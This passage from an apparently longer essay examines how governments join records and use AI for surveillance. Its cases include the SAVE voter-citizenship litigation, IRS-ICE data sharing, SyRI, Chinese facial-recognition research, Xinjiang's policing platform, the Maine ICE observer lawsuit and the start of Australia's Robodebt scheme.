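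This means the agency writes its own exception. In autumn 2025, DHS added a "Routine Use L" for exchanging records with SSA and others to determine citizenship, and SSA added a "Routine Use No. 49" for sending citizenship data to DHS. A court can still rule that the new purpose is incompatible with the old one, but only if someone entitled to sue does so. Agencies publish these notices in the Federal Register, which few people besides lawyers and campaign groups read.

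The 1988 amendments added rules for computer matching. Agencies that compare their records must sign a written agreement. Before they cut someone's benefits because of a match, they must normally check it independently and give the person notice and a chance to reply. These are sensible protections against false matches, but the Act's definition of a "matching program" mainly covers federal benefits and federal payrolls. The Act therefore seems to give more protection to a person whose food stamps depend on a match than to one whose voter registration does.

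Congress strengthened protections for tax records in 1976, after President Nixon had tried to use them against his enemies. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and related information confidential unless a statute specifically allows disclosure, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot create an exception by publishing a notice. The IRS may give some information to an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax, but the agency has to supply the person's name and address and explain why it wants the information.

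### The case for joining records

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agencies to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" so they could find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had thirty days to drop internal guidance that hindered sharing, and had to review their regulations, including System of Records Notices. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held in contractors' databases.

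The government argues that officials pay the wrong people because they cannot see what other officials already know. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies reported about $162 billion in improper payments for the 2024 financial year. GAO said in 2025 that carrying out its outstanding recommendations on duplicated, overlapping and fragmented programmes could save $100 billion or more.

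These figures show that the problem is real, but not how much of it joining records would fix. The fraud estimate comes from a simulation based on data from 2018 to 2022, which includes the chaotic pandemic programmes. Improper payments include underpayments and payments with missing paperwork. And agencies can duplicate each other's work even when nothing stops them from sharing data.

A smaller example is more persuasive. Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to SSA's full list of deaths to stop payments to people who had died. The Treasury announced in January 2025 that this had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. The match had a defined purpose and was easy to check, and purpose limitation did not prevent it. The March order called for far wider access and did not come from Congress. It required agencies to act consistently with the law, so it could not repeal the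 Privacy Act or Section 6103.

The case for the new SAVE is similar. Federal law forbids noncitizens to vote in federal elections, and states previously had no good way to check most people on their rolls. If SSA's file can confirm a voter's citizenship in seconds, that voter does not have to find a birth certificate. In asking the Supreme Court to restore the system, Solicitor General D. John Sauer argued that blocking it made ineligible voters harder to detect and undermined public confidence in elections. The strength of this case depends partly on how common noncitizen voting is. The system flagged 28,635 of 65 million voters, about 0.04 percent. That count includes people flagged by mistake, and noncitizens who were registered may not have voted.

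### What Judge Sooknanan found

The new SAVE resulted from a separate executive order on elections, which Trump signed on 25 March 2025. It required DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and SSA to make its databases available for those checks. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the expanded system on 22 May. Neither had published a Privacy Act notice or asked for comments.

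In September the League of Women Voters, which registers and informs voters, sued together with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Government lawyers would not tell the court whether the Privacy Act applied to the change, though DHS had for years published notices for earlier versions of SAVE. They conceded that if the Act applied, the change was big enough to need a notice.

The agencies published notices on 31 October and 12 November, more than five months after the launch. They invited comments but said the modified system was effective immediately, so the right to comment was of little use.

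DHS also knew about the problems. Its internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 described the modified system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that inaccuracies in SSA's data "could cause incomplete or false results". SSA cautioned that its citizenship information might be out of date when used for other purposes.

By the time Sooknanan ruled on 22 June 2026, the plaintiffs had identified people this had hurt. Four naturalised citizens in Texas had received demands to prove their citizenship within thirty days. Two sent the documents and stayed registered. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two. One of them found out only afterwards, and both were still off the rolls when they gave their statements. Texas had also announced that it would refer people it deemed noncitizens to its attorney general if they had voted.

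A League member in Virginia had tried to prevent the problem by updating SSA's citizenship record before the November 2025 elections, but failed. Most people in this position would not know that their record needed correcting.

Sooknanan found that the system broke several laws:

- The Social Security Act forbids disclosure of Social Security numbers and related records obtained under laws passed since October 1990. The system disclosed both.
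- The Privacy Act restricts disclosure without consent and requires notice and comment before a change like this one. The agencies broke both its substantive and its procedural rules.
- The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review what agencies do, forbids arbitrary decisions and decisions beyond an agency's legal authority. She found both faults.

The government argued that immigration statutes authorised the sharing anyway, but the judge disagreed. She set aside the modified system and the two notices. The order did not cover the older SAVE, which benefit offices had used for decades.

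Sooknanan did not decide the plaintiffs' constitutional arguments or their claim that the data were too inaccurate to satisfy the Privacy Act, because the other violations were enough. This leaves open how accurate a citizenship check would have to be if Congress authorised one. A new statute could cure most of the faults she identified even if the errors in SSA records remained.

### The fight over the remedy

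The government asked to keep running the system during its appeal. Sooknanan refused on 8 July and called the government's claims of harm "manufactured", according to EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database* (2026), a statement from one of the plaintiffs.

The government's lawyers argued in their *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that no law stops the federal government from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship.

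On 4 September the D.C. Circuit also refused, by two votes to one. Much of its reasoning was about timing. During months of argument in the lower court, the government had said only that other statutes overrode the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule, never that SAVE complied with it. Its lawyers first claimed compliance after they had lost, and then passed up Sooknanan's invitation to present the argument to her properly. The majority would not let them make up for this in an emergency motion, and added that the new argument did not look strong enough anyway.

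Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, arguing that SAVE returns information about people whom states have already identified and does not give the states Social Security numbers (Smith, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). This is reasonable for the states, which see only the number they submitted. It is a weaker argument for the exchange between SSA and DHS, because DHS can submit four digits of a number and receive all nine. Both sides accepted that the confidentiality rule covers transfers between federal agencies.

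On 25 September, the Supreme Court sided with the government in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), suspending Sooknanan's ruling while the appeal continues. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. The majority pointed out that the law still allows inquiries about individuals, so blocking SAVE hampered federal help with the coming midterms.

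Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting. NPR quotes only the majority's reasoning about harm to the government. The order lets SAVE operate until the appeal settles whether the system is legal, even though the only court to give full judgment on it found it unlawful.

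### Tax addresses for immigration officers

Tax confidentiality has held up better. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for decades the IRS assured them it would keep their information confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed on a procedure for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request the addresses of people under criminal investigation. ICE requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it about 47,000.

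In November 2025 federal district judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the arrangement. The following February she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by supplying addresses when ICE's requests lacked the address information the statute requires. Section 6103 allows this exception only when investigators already know roughly whom they want and where that person lives, but the IRS had treated it as a way to look people up in bulk.

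On 8 September 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the block on the IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The panel found that the coalition that brought the case had standing and that the arrangement was likely unlawful, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The injunction is preliminary, so a final judgment is still to come.

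A different group had lost in the same appeals court earlier in 2026, when it challenged the written agreement between the departments. The judges held that a memorandum that only explains disclosures a statute already allows has no legal effect of its own for a court to review. The later case succeeded by challenging what the IRS did. This distinction helps future challengers, but they will need evidence of what an agency did, and agencies rarely volunteer it.

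The tax case was also easier than SAVE in one respect, because Section 6103 specifies what a request must contain, so a judge can count the requests that fail. The Privacy Act's phrase "compatible purpose" leaves much more room for argument.

### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records and look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law allowed agencies to pool up to seventeen categories of data, including work, fines, property, debts, benefits and education. An organisation replaced names with codes, ran the data through a risk model and restored the names only of people the model flagged. Ministry analysts then reviewed these cases before sending risk reports to the participating agencies. The government ran SyRI in a few poorer neighbourhoods.

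In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it, but they objected that outsiders could not check the system. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret and did not automatically tell people that it had analysed their data or produced a report on them. The court could not rule out that the system treated people unfairly because of where they lived.

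The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But in 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch authorities had continued to profile neighbourhoods with a pared-down version. Parliament also took up a bill, which critics called "Super SyRI", that allows several partnerships of public and some private bodies to combine data on fraud and organised crime. The Dutch Senate passed it in 2024, after amendments added safeguards. The ruling forced the government to go back to parliament and argue for the power to join records for such purposes, but it did not settle whether the state may do so.

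In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to analyse data from many of their own files together. Police in Hesse were already doing this about 14,000 times a year. They had mostly obtained the data lawfully, so a defender of the laws could argue that the software only found what officers were entitled to know.

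The court rejected that view. It held that automated analysis can interfere with people's rights separately from the original data collection, because it produces knowledge that no single file contained. Police files also include witnesses, victims and people who once reported a stolen bicycle, and a broad search can draw them into an investigation. The court did not ban the technology, but it held that police need a stronger justification when the data and the method are more intrusive. Far-reaching analysis requires a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty.

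Hamburg's provision became void immediately, before its police had used it. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to write a new law, and its police faced tighter limits in the meantime. The state met the deadline and kept the software. Bavaria and other states have since adopted similar tools, and the civil rights group GFF has brought new constitutional complaints against Hesse's revised law and Bavaria's.

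The German court's approach avoids a weakness in American law. The Privacy Act mainly regulates disclosure, so an agency that already holds a great deal of data can analyse it in new ways with relatively few obstacles. German legislators now have to justify the analysis itself. They have a fairly clear choice between letting the police search less data by simpler methods on weaker grounds and letting them search more on stronger grounds. The new complaints suggest that legislators may not choose well.

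### Delay and standing

The new SAVE had run for thirteen months, and states had sent tens of millions of voter records through it, before Sooknanan set it aside. Her ruling kept it off for about three months. The plaintiffs had asked her to suspend it in the autumn of 2025, but she refused in November because they had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. States then used the system, and some of the League's members lost their registrations. The plaintiffs won the case with evidence of this harm, which they had wanted to prevent.

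American federal courts hear only people with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can put right. Standing is hard to show in cases about data, because people usually cannot tell whether an official has looked at their record. In 2025 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought that a group of plaintiffs probably lacked standing to challenge officials' access to their government records, partly because they had not alleged that anyone had examined their particular entries. But in 2026 the full Fourth Circuit held, in a case about Social Security Administration data, that improper disclosure resembles the old legal wrong of prying into someone's private affairs, whether or not the victim knows about it.

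Sooknanan followed the second decision and also compared a false report of noncitizenship to defamation. The government replied that calling a former noncitizen a current noncitizen is nothing like calling someone a potential terrorist. She thought this argument bordered on the absurd, because voting as a noncitizen is a crime.

States can fail this test too. In another election order, on mail voting, Trump told DHS to compile lists of citizens in each state. Several states sued, and a district court in Massachusetts blocked the order. In August 2026 the Supreme Court let the government go ahead for now in *Trump v. California* (2026), because the states' injury was not yet concrete or imminent enough. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) notes that the majority did not decide whether the order was lawful. In her dissent, Jackson said the government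 had not defended the order's lawfulness before the Court.

A lawsuit filed before officials use the data may therefore be premature, but waiting for proof of harm may leave it too late to prevent that harm. European procedure makes it easier to sue early. Dutch law allowed campaign groups to challenge SyRI on behalf of the public. In Germany, people can challenge a surveillance law directly if they would probably never learn that the police had applied it to them.

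The threat of damages does little to deter agencies from violating the Privacy Act. People can claim damages only if an agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully and they suffered actual loss. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, sued after investigators compared pilots' licences with Social Security disability records and discovered that he had HIV. He had hidden it from the aviation authorities and pleaded guilty to making a false statement, but a district judge found that the government had violated the Act. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could recover nothing for mental distress, the only harm he claimed.

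### Data that has already moved

Courts can block future transfers far more easily than they can undo past ones. Kollar-Kotelly's order came about three months after ICE had received the addresses. In a separate case in February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred immigration officials from using them. That remedy is stronger, but enforcing it depends on knowing where the addresses went, and the IRS cannot see whether an officer has copied one into a case file.

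SAVE raises the same difficulty. While Sooknanan's ruling was in force, DHS kept using SSA data "in certain cases" to help determine whether people had voted illegally, as PBS News found in the administration's court filings. DHS also started its own search for noncitizens on state voter rolls in August 2026. A federal whistleblower called the search rushed and full of errors, while DHS said it was working diligently and professionally.

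States have some power to limit the copying without first winning a lawsuit, because using SAVE is voluntary. A state that does not upload its voter roll does not give DHS a list of its voters by that route. Engineers have also proposed databases that can answer a question without handing over the underlying record. In the states that did upload their rolls, individual voters had no choice about it, and people whom SSA's file wrongly lists as noncitizens will keep getting the same answer until somebody corrects the file.

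## What AI adds to surveillance, and its measured political effects

Once an agency has joined its files, somebody still has to read them. A thousand street cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day, so watching all of it would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Agencies have therefore usually collected far more than they looked at. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

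AI makes much of this reading cheap. There is decent evidence from China that this helps a government suppress unrest, but much less evidence about its effects in democracies.

### Searching after the fact

Speech recognition turns phone calls into text, and a language model can pick out the calls about a planned march even if no caller uses that word. Rozenshtein notes that FBI algorithms already assess thousands of calls a day to the bureau's tip line for threat level and credibility.

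Because searching recordings now takes little effort, an agency also no longer has to decide in advance whom to watch. If it keeps its recordings, it can pick a person today and look up where they were last month. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. The cameras did not stop them from gathering, but the New York Times reported that police later traced participants through their faces and phones.

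Facial recognition software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, it compares the stranger's list with every list in a gallery and returns the closest matches above a threshold that the operator sets. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the right person, but it also produces more wrong matches. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *q* and the gallery holds *N* photos, a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns about *qN* wrong candidates. For example, if *q* is one in a million and *N* is ten million, the search returns about ten innocent people.

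According to Rozenshtein, the best facial recognition systems are more than 99.9% accurate, and Clearview AI, which serves American police, has collected more than 60 billion images. An accuracy figure like this means little without the size of the gallery and the quality of the photos.

Agencies can also buy data instead of collecting it. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to brokers, who sell the data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Some agencies have argued that they don't need one to buy similar data from a broker. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had used purchased location data without following privacy rules. The investigators also learned of an employee who had used such data to track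 colleagues.

A broker's file may contain no names, but they are usually easy to add. A phone's overnight location is probably its owner's home, and property records often give a name for the address. The phone's daytime stops then suggest a job, a church, a clinic or a political meeting. Software can do for everyone in the file what a detective could do by hand for one phone. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for this kind of domestic surveillance.

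### Did 20 people replace 2,000?

The most quoted figure for the labour that AI saves comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Rozenshtein describes Maven as a video analysis programme that lets 20 people do work that used to require 2,000. If police could make the same saving, the labour cost that limited the Stasi would almost disappear.

The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief, which makes a narrower claim. Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System in exercises, had matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The Airborne team had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq team had more than 2,000 staff behind it.

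Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved with the system and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The brief makes the comparison in two sentences and doesn't explain how anyone scored the two teams. It also compares a war to an exercise that ends with shots at practice targets. The claim may well be roughly true of those two teams, but it isn't a measurement of video analysis, let alone of police work.

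Much of the saving probably came from joining data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the assembling but no analysis, each analyst would be about 33 times as productive.

Other estimates of the gain are smaller. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. The faster targeting was also less accurate, at least early on. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps' soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment.

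### What police gain

The case for giving police these tools is that detectives often have a picture of a suspect but no name, and victims benefit if a search takes minutes instead of weeks.

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it reported 962 arrests from scanning more than three million faces. It also reported ten false alerts, fewer than one per 300,000 faces, and eight of the ten involved Black people. The arrest count does not show how many of the people arrested would have been caught without the cameras, or whether crime fell.

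Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied crime in 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, comparing changes in cities whose police adopted facial recognition with changes in cities that had not yet done so. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and they found no evidence that it widened racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. However, cities chose when to adopt, and a police force that buys new software may also be improving in other ways.

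These results depend on what officers do with a match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family in January 2020, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to blurry video of a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, a rule that adds little burden and keeps most of the software's benefit.

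### Unrest and police purchases in China

The political effects of surveillance are harder to measure. Governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble, so simple comparisons between places are misleading, as they are with the Stasi's informers.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) got around part of this problem. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and almost three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019. From the contracts, they identified purchases of facial recognition systems by the police and other public security bodies. They then followed each prefecture, a unit of local government around a city, from quarter to quarter.

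A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. One standard deviation was a large increase, at 18.5 events a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4 per prefecture. It was so large because a few prefectures had very many events.

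Some hidden local change might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that weather could predict. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm or heavy rain affects whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture, and local officials do not control the weather. The estimated effect was larger with this method, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

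The second question was whether the purchases work. Here the researchers took weather that usually favours unrest and checked whether it produced less of it where police already owned more facial recognition. Their main estimate comes to roughly:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

*A* is the police's existing stock of facial recognition contracts, measured in standard deviations above the average. Each extra standard deviation cuts the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The estimate is not very precise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions, and only at the looser 10% level in the other two.

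High-resolution cameras had no detectable effect without the software. Where police had bought both, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. This is probably the best evidence that automated analysis has political effects, since recordings seem to have done little to suppress unrest until police could search them.

A year after buying the software, police forces were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. These changes are better evidence than the Maven figure that such systems replace some police labour, though the reduction is far smaller than a hundredfold.

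Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect on unrest, so a generally modern local government does not explain the result. They found that a history of unrest does not explain it either. But police purchases are not random, even though the weather is, so some unmeasured difference between the prefectures could still be responsible.

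The data on unrest come from news reports in a country that censors news. Beraja and colleagues respond that censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that they got similar results for events of differing sensitivity. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The contracts do not show what police did with the software, so police may have used it to arrest organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they knew about it. The researchers also say that China does not owe its political stability primarily to AI.

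The purchases also helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first contract from a police force in an area prone to unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

### Targeted arrests and public spending

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu examines what a dictatorship does with better information about its people. A ruler who does not know which citizens are dangerous can keep people content by spending on things that benefit everyone, such as schools and clinics, but much of the money goes to people who would never have rebelled. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

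Xu tested this in Chinese counties, which introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, by comparing changes in counties that had a system with changes in those that did not yet have one. After a system arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. This comparison is reliable only if the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is hard to guarantee because officials may have installed systems first where they already planned a crackdown.

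If Xu is right, surveillance also hurts people who never thought of protesting, because their local government has less reason to keep them happy. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar worry, that states become less responsive to their people when they depend on them less.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Statistics on contracts cannot show how a software alert leads to a police visit. The best-documented case of this is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app, had a German security firm reverse-engineer it, and published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

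The platform collects data from checkpoints, cameras, devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones, and records such as electricity use. Officials add more by visiting people at home. The app has many fields, including a person's blood type, height, car colour and religious practice.

The central system then looks for behavior the authorities consider suspicious. It may flag someone who uses a phone registered to another person, consumes more electricity than usual or stays abroad too long. Much of this seems to work by simple "if this, then that" rules, which can still do great harm if the police act on them.

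Next, the system sends a task to a local officer's app. The officer visits the person, asks questions and may check their phone for any of 51 listed tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The officer reports back and records whether the case needs further investigation. Some people then go home, while others go to a police station or an internment camp.

According to official documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated.

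In 2020, Human Rights Watch reported on a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, which shows why the platform flagged some of them. The platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

The woman's case meets almost none of the requirements on the contestability checklist. She could not have known that calls from her sister counted against her, and she had no independent judge to appeal to.

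### Bad data and disorganised states

Some scholars doubt that surveillance makes authoritarian states as effective as people fear. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that fear distorts the data these regimes feed their systems. Citizens hide what they think and local officials report good news to their superiors, so software trained on this data may make leaders more confident without making them better informed.

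The Xinjiang platform offers some support for this. It flagged people with high electricity bills, so anyone using it to find violent extremists would waste a lot of time. It also did not save labour on balance. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised in Xinjiang in a single year, and the authorities sent more than a million officials into people's homes. Elsewhere in China, police hiring fell after forces bought facial recognition, so whether the technology saves labour seems to depend on how much the state is trying to do.

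Chinese agencies also lose control of the data they collect. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell a Shanghai police database that reportedly covered about a billion people. The database had been accessible online without a password for more than a year.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI gives rulers an accurate picture of society. But an inaccurate system can still harm the people it watches, as it did when 15,683 people were sent to camps after one week of flags. Arresting some of the wrong people may even help a government that wants to frighten the population.

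### How far the Chinese results travel

The studies by Xu and by Beraja and colleagues both compare places within one authoritarian country, so they estimate the effect of more surveillance when the courts, the press and the ruling party stay the same. They don't estimate what the same software would do in a democracy such as the United States.

The technical part of the result should apply fairly well in other countries. A camera network is more useful to any police force that can search its recordings, and any government might buy surveillance technology after a riot. The political part depends on what happens after the search. In a democracy, peaceful protest is legal, a judge can release someone detained for it, and a newspaper can report the detention. Xu's trade-off also weakens if officials lose their jobs when they neglect schools and clinics.

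A fall in unrest would also be harder to interpret in a democracy, because it would be a benefit if it meant fewer riots but a loss if it meant fewer lawful marches. The Chinese data combine the two.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), from the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. These imports coincided with declines in the quality of the importing countries' institutions. The trade data cannot show whether the technology caused the decline or whether governments that were already turning authoritarian sought it out.

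### Do people censor themselves?

Surveillance could do political damage in a democracy even without arrests, if people avoid lawful activities because someone might be watching. This avoidance is difficult to measure, but Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is one of the better attempts, using data from Wikipedia.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months spanning the revelations. Views had been rising before June 2013, but then fell by about a fifth and kept declining. Less sensitive articles did not show the same change.

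The timing makes self-censorship a plausible explanation. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in several countries also searched Google less for terms that might get them into trouble with the US government. But we cannot tell from total page views who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway. The surveillance had been going on for years before the public learned of it in June 2013. Government secrecy may therefore reduce the chilling effect while making the surveillance impossible to challenge.

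The two studies suggest that people in democracies change their behaviour when they learn they may be watched, even though nobody has threatened them personally. But neither study involved AI, and reading about car bombs is very different from organising a protest.

### Files on observers in Maine

In Maine, some people say they did get threats. In January 2026, ICE sent 24 teams to the state for what it called Operation Catch of the Day. Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, told NPR about seeing masked agents while driving to work in the car of their spouse, Carlyn Williams. Pantos stopped and watched for a few minutes from at least ten feet away. Hours later, Williams got a call from a blocked number. The caller allegedly warned that people who did this sort of thing might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

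Pantos and Williams later joined two other residents, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, in a federal lawsuit against DHS, ICE and other agencies. The legal advocacy group Protect Democracy had filed the suit on 23 February, according to its case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that agents violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by keeping records on people for lawfully observing officers and by trying to scare them off.

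The allegations about dossiers became public on 2 October, when the plaintiffs filed a redacted request for an injunction. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) summarises them from a Wired article. An agent known as "J.C." allegedly ran a number plate through Accurint, a commercial LexisNexis database, and then made the telephone call. He also allegedly sent pictures of two other people to a border officer for facial recognition.

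J.C. reportedly created profiles of six people in ICE's Investigative Case Management system, which Palantir built and runs, though the government says eight. The profiles of the two people in the pictures reportedly carried the label "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". These steps resemble the uses of purchased data and face searches described above, and none of them needed a large team.

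Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that J.C. classified Williams in an investigative database, and that this record later led officers to detain Williams and Pantos at the border. The couple say Pantos was the one who had stopped to watch that morning. The agent seems to have used the license plate to identify Williams as the car's owner.

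The government has denied most of this. Early in the case it said that a few officers had made empty threats contrary to DHS policy. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the government's lawyer told the court that a search had found no data on Fagan or Hilton, and that the government did not know what had happened to the photos agents took of them. The court refused emergency relief on 23 March because it could not tell from the evidence so far whether there was an agency-wide policy or only misconduct by a few agents.

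In October a DHS spokesperson called the new claims "meritless" and said the lawsuit rested on "the lie" that DHS runs a database of domestic terrorists. The government has also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the incidents were isolated, violated its policy, and did not amount to unconstitutional retaliation. McKay quotes no reply from Palantir. The company's general position is that it supplies software and its customers control the data.

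DHS could be right that no database of domestic terrorists exists even if, as the plaintiffs allege, agents put observers into an ordinary system for criminal investigations. According to OPB's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), ICE denied in a letter to Congress that it has such a database, but JoAnna Suriani, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, reads the letter as evidence that the agency knowingly keeps records on observers whom agents accuse of possible interference.

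Some of the plaintiffs' evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents were acting on their own. When one team reported what it was doing with some observers, the operation's command centre allegedly answered "Take em home", which the plaintiffs understand as an instruction to lead the observers to their own houses. They also say the department's official witness testified that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. However, the plaintiffs chose these quotations, and the court has not yet weighed them against the government's evidence. As of late November, Protect Democracy's list of filings showed no ruling on the injunction.

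Others have made similar accusations. On 24 July EPIC and three legal observers sued DHS over what they call a secret policy of collecting records on protesters. A complaint quoted by Common Dreams alleges that agents in Chicago routinely scanned people's faces, and that agents around the country have addressed observers by their full names although the observers never identified themselves. NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reports that Common Cause, a group that campaigns on democracy, filed its own case in September. The Intercept (2026) has sued for government records on the subject, saying DHS refused to comply with its requests. Several lawsuits making the same claim do not prove it, but they make it less likely that the claim depends entirely on one agent in Maine.

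Williams and Pantos say they have stopped observing, and Hilton and Fagan say they do less of it or take precautions. They have an interest in saying so in court, and four people are too few to generalize from. Still, anyone who got such a phone call and was later detained at the border would have good reason to stop.

The plaintiffs want the court to remove the classification from Williams's record and bar agents from restoring it without an independent legal basis. They learned about the entries only because the lawsuit required the government to hand over documents and let agents testify. That disclosure covered agents from two of the 24 teams. People who watched the other 22 teams have no comparable way to find out whether agents opened files on them.

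## Automated decisions and enforcement on a large scale

In Maine, agents allegedly picked out individual observers and opened files on them. Benefits agencies have built systems to accuse people without any official choosing them first. In late 2016, an Australian department was using one to send 20,000 notices a week. The program was far simpler than today's AI, and the department unlawfully took money from hundreds of thousands of people.

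### From a flag to a debt

Software compares two records and flags a mismatch, for example when a tax file shows more income than a person reported to the benefits office. The agency presumes it overpaid the person and sends a notice asking for an explanation. If no satisfactory answer arrives by the deadline, the software records a debt and often adds a penalty. The agency then collects the money by cutting current benefits, seizing a tax refund or hiring a debt collector.

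Most of the harm comes from presuming that claimants who don't reply owe the debt. A mismatch is a reason to ask a question, and officials used to treat it that way. They read the file, contacted the claimant and wrote to the employer, which took so long that they could pursue only the most suspicious cases. If silence counts as proof, the agency has to do little more than send a letter to accuse another person. Claimants have to find old payslips to defend themselves, and the agency can most easily establish debts against people who never open the letter.

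### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared its records with the tax office's, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. In 2015 the government approved a plan to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

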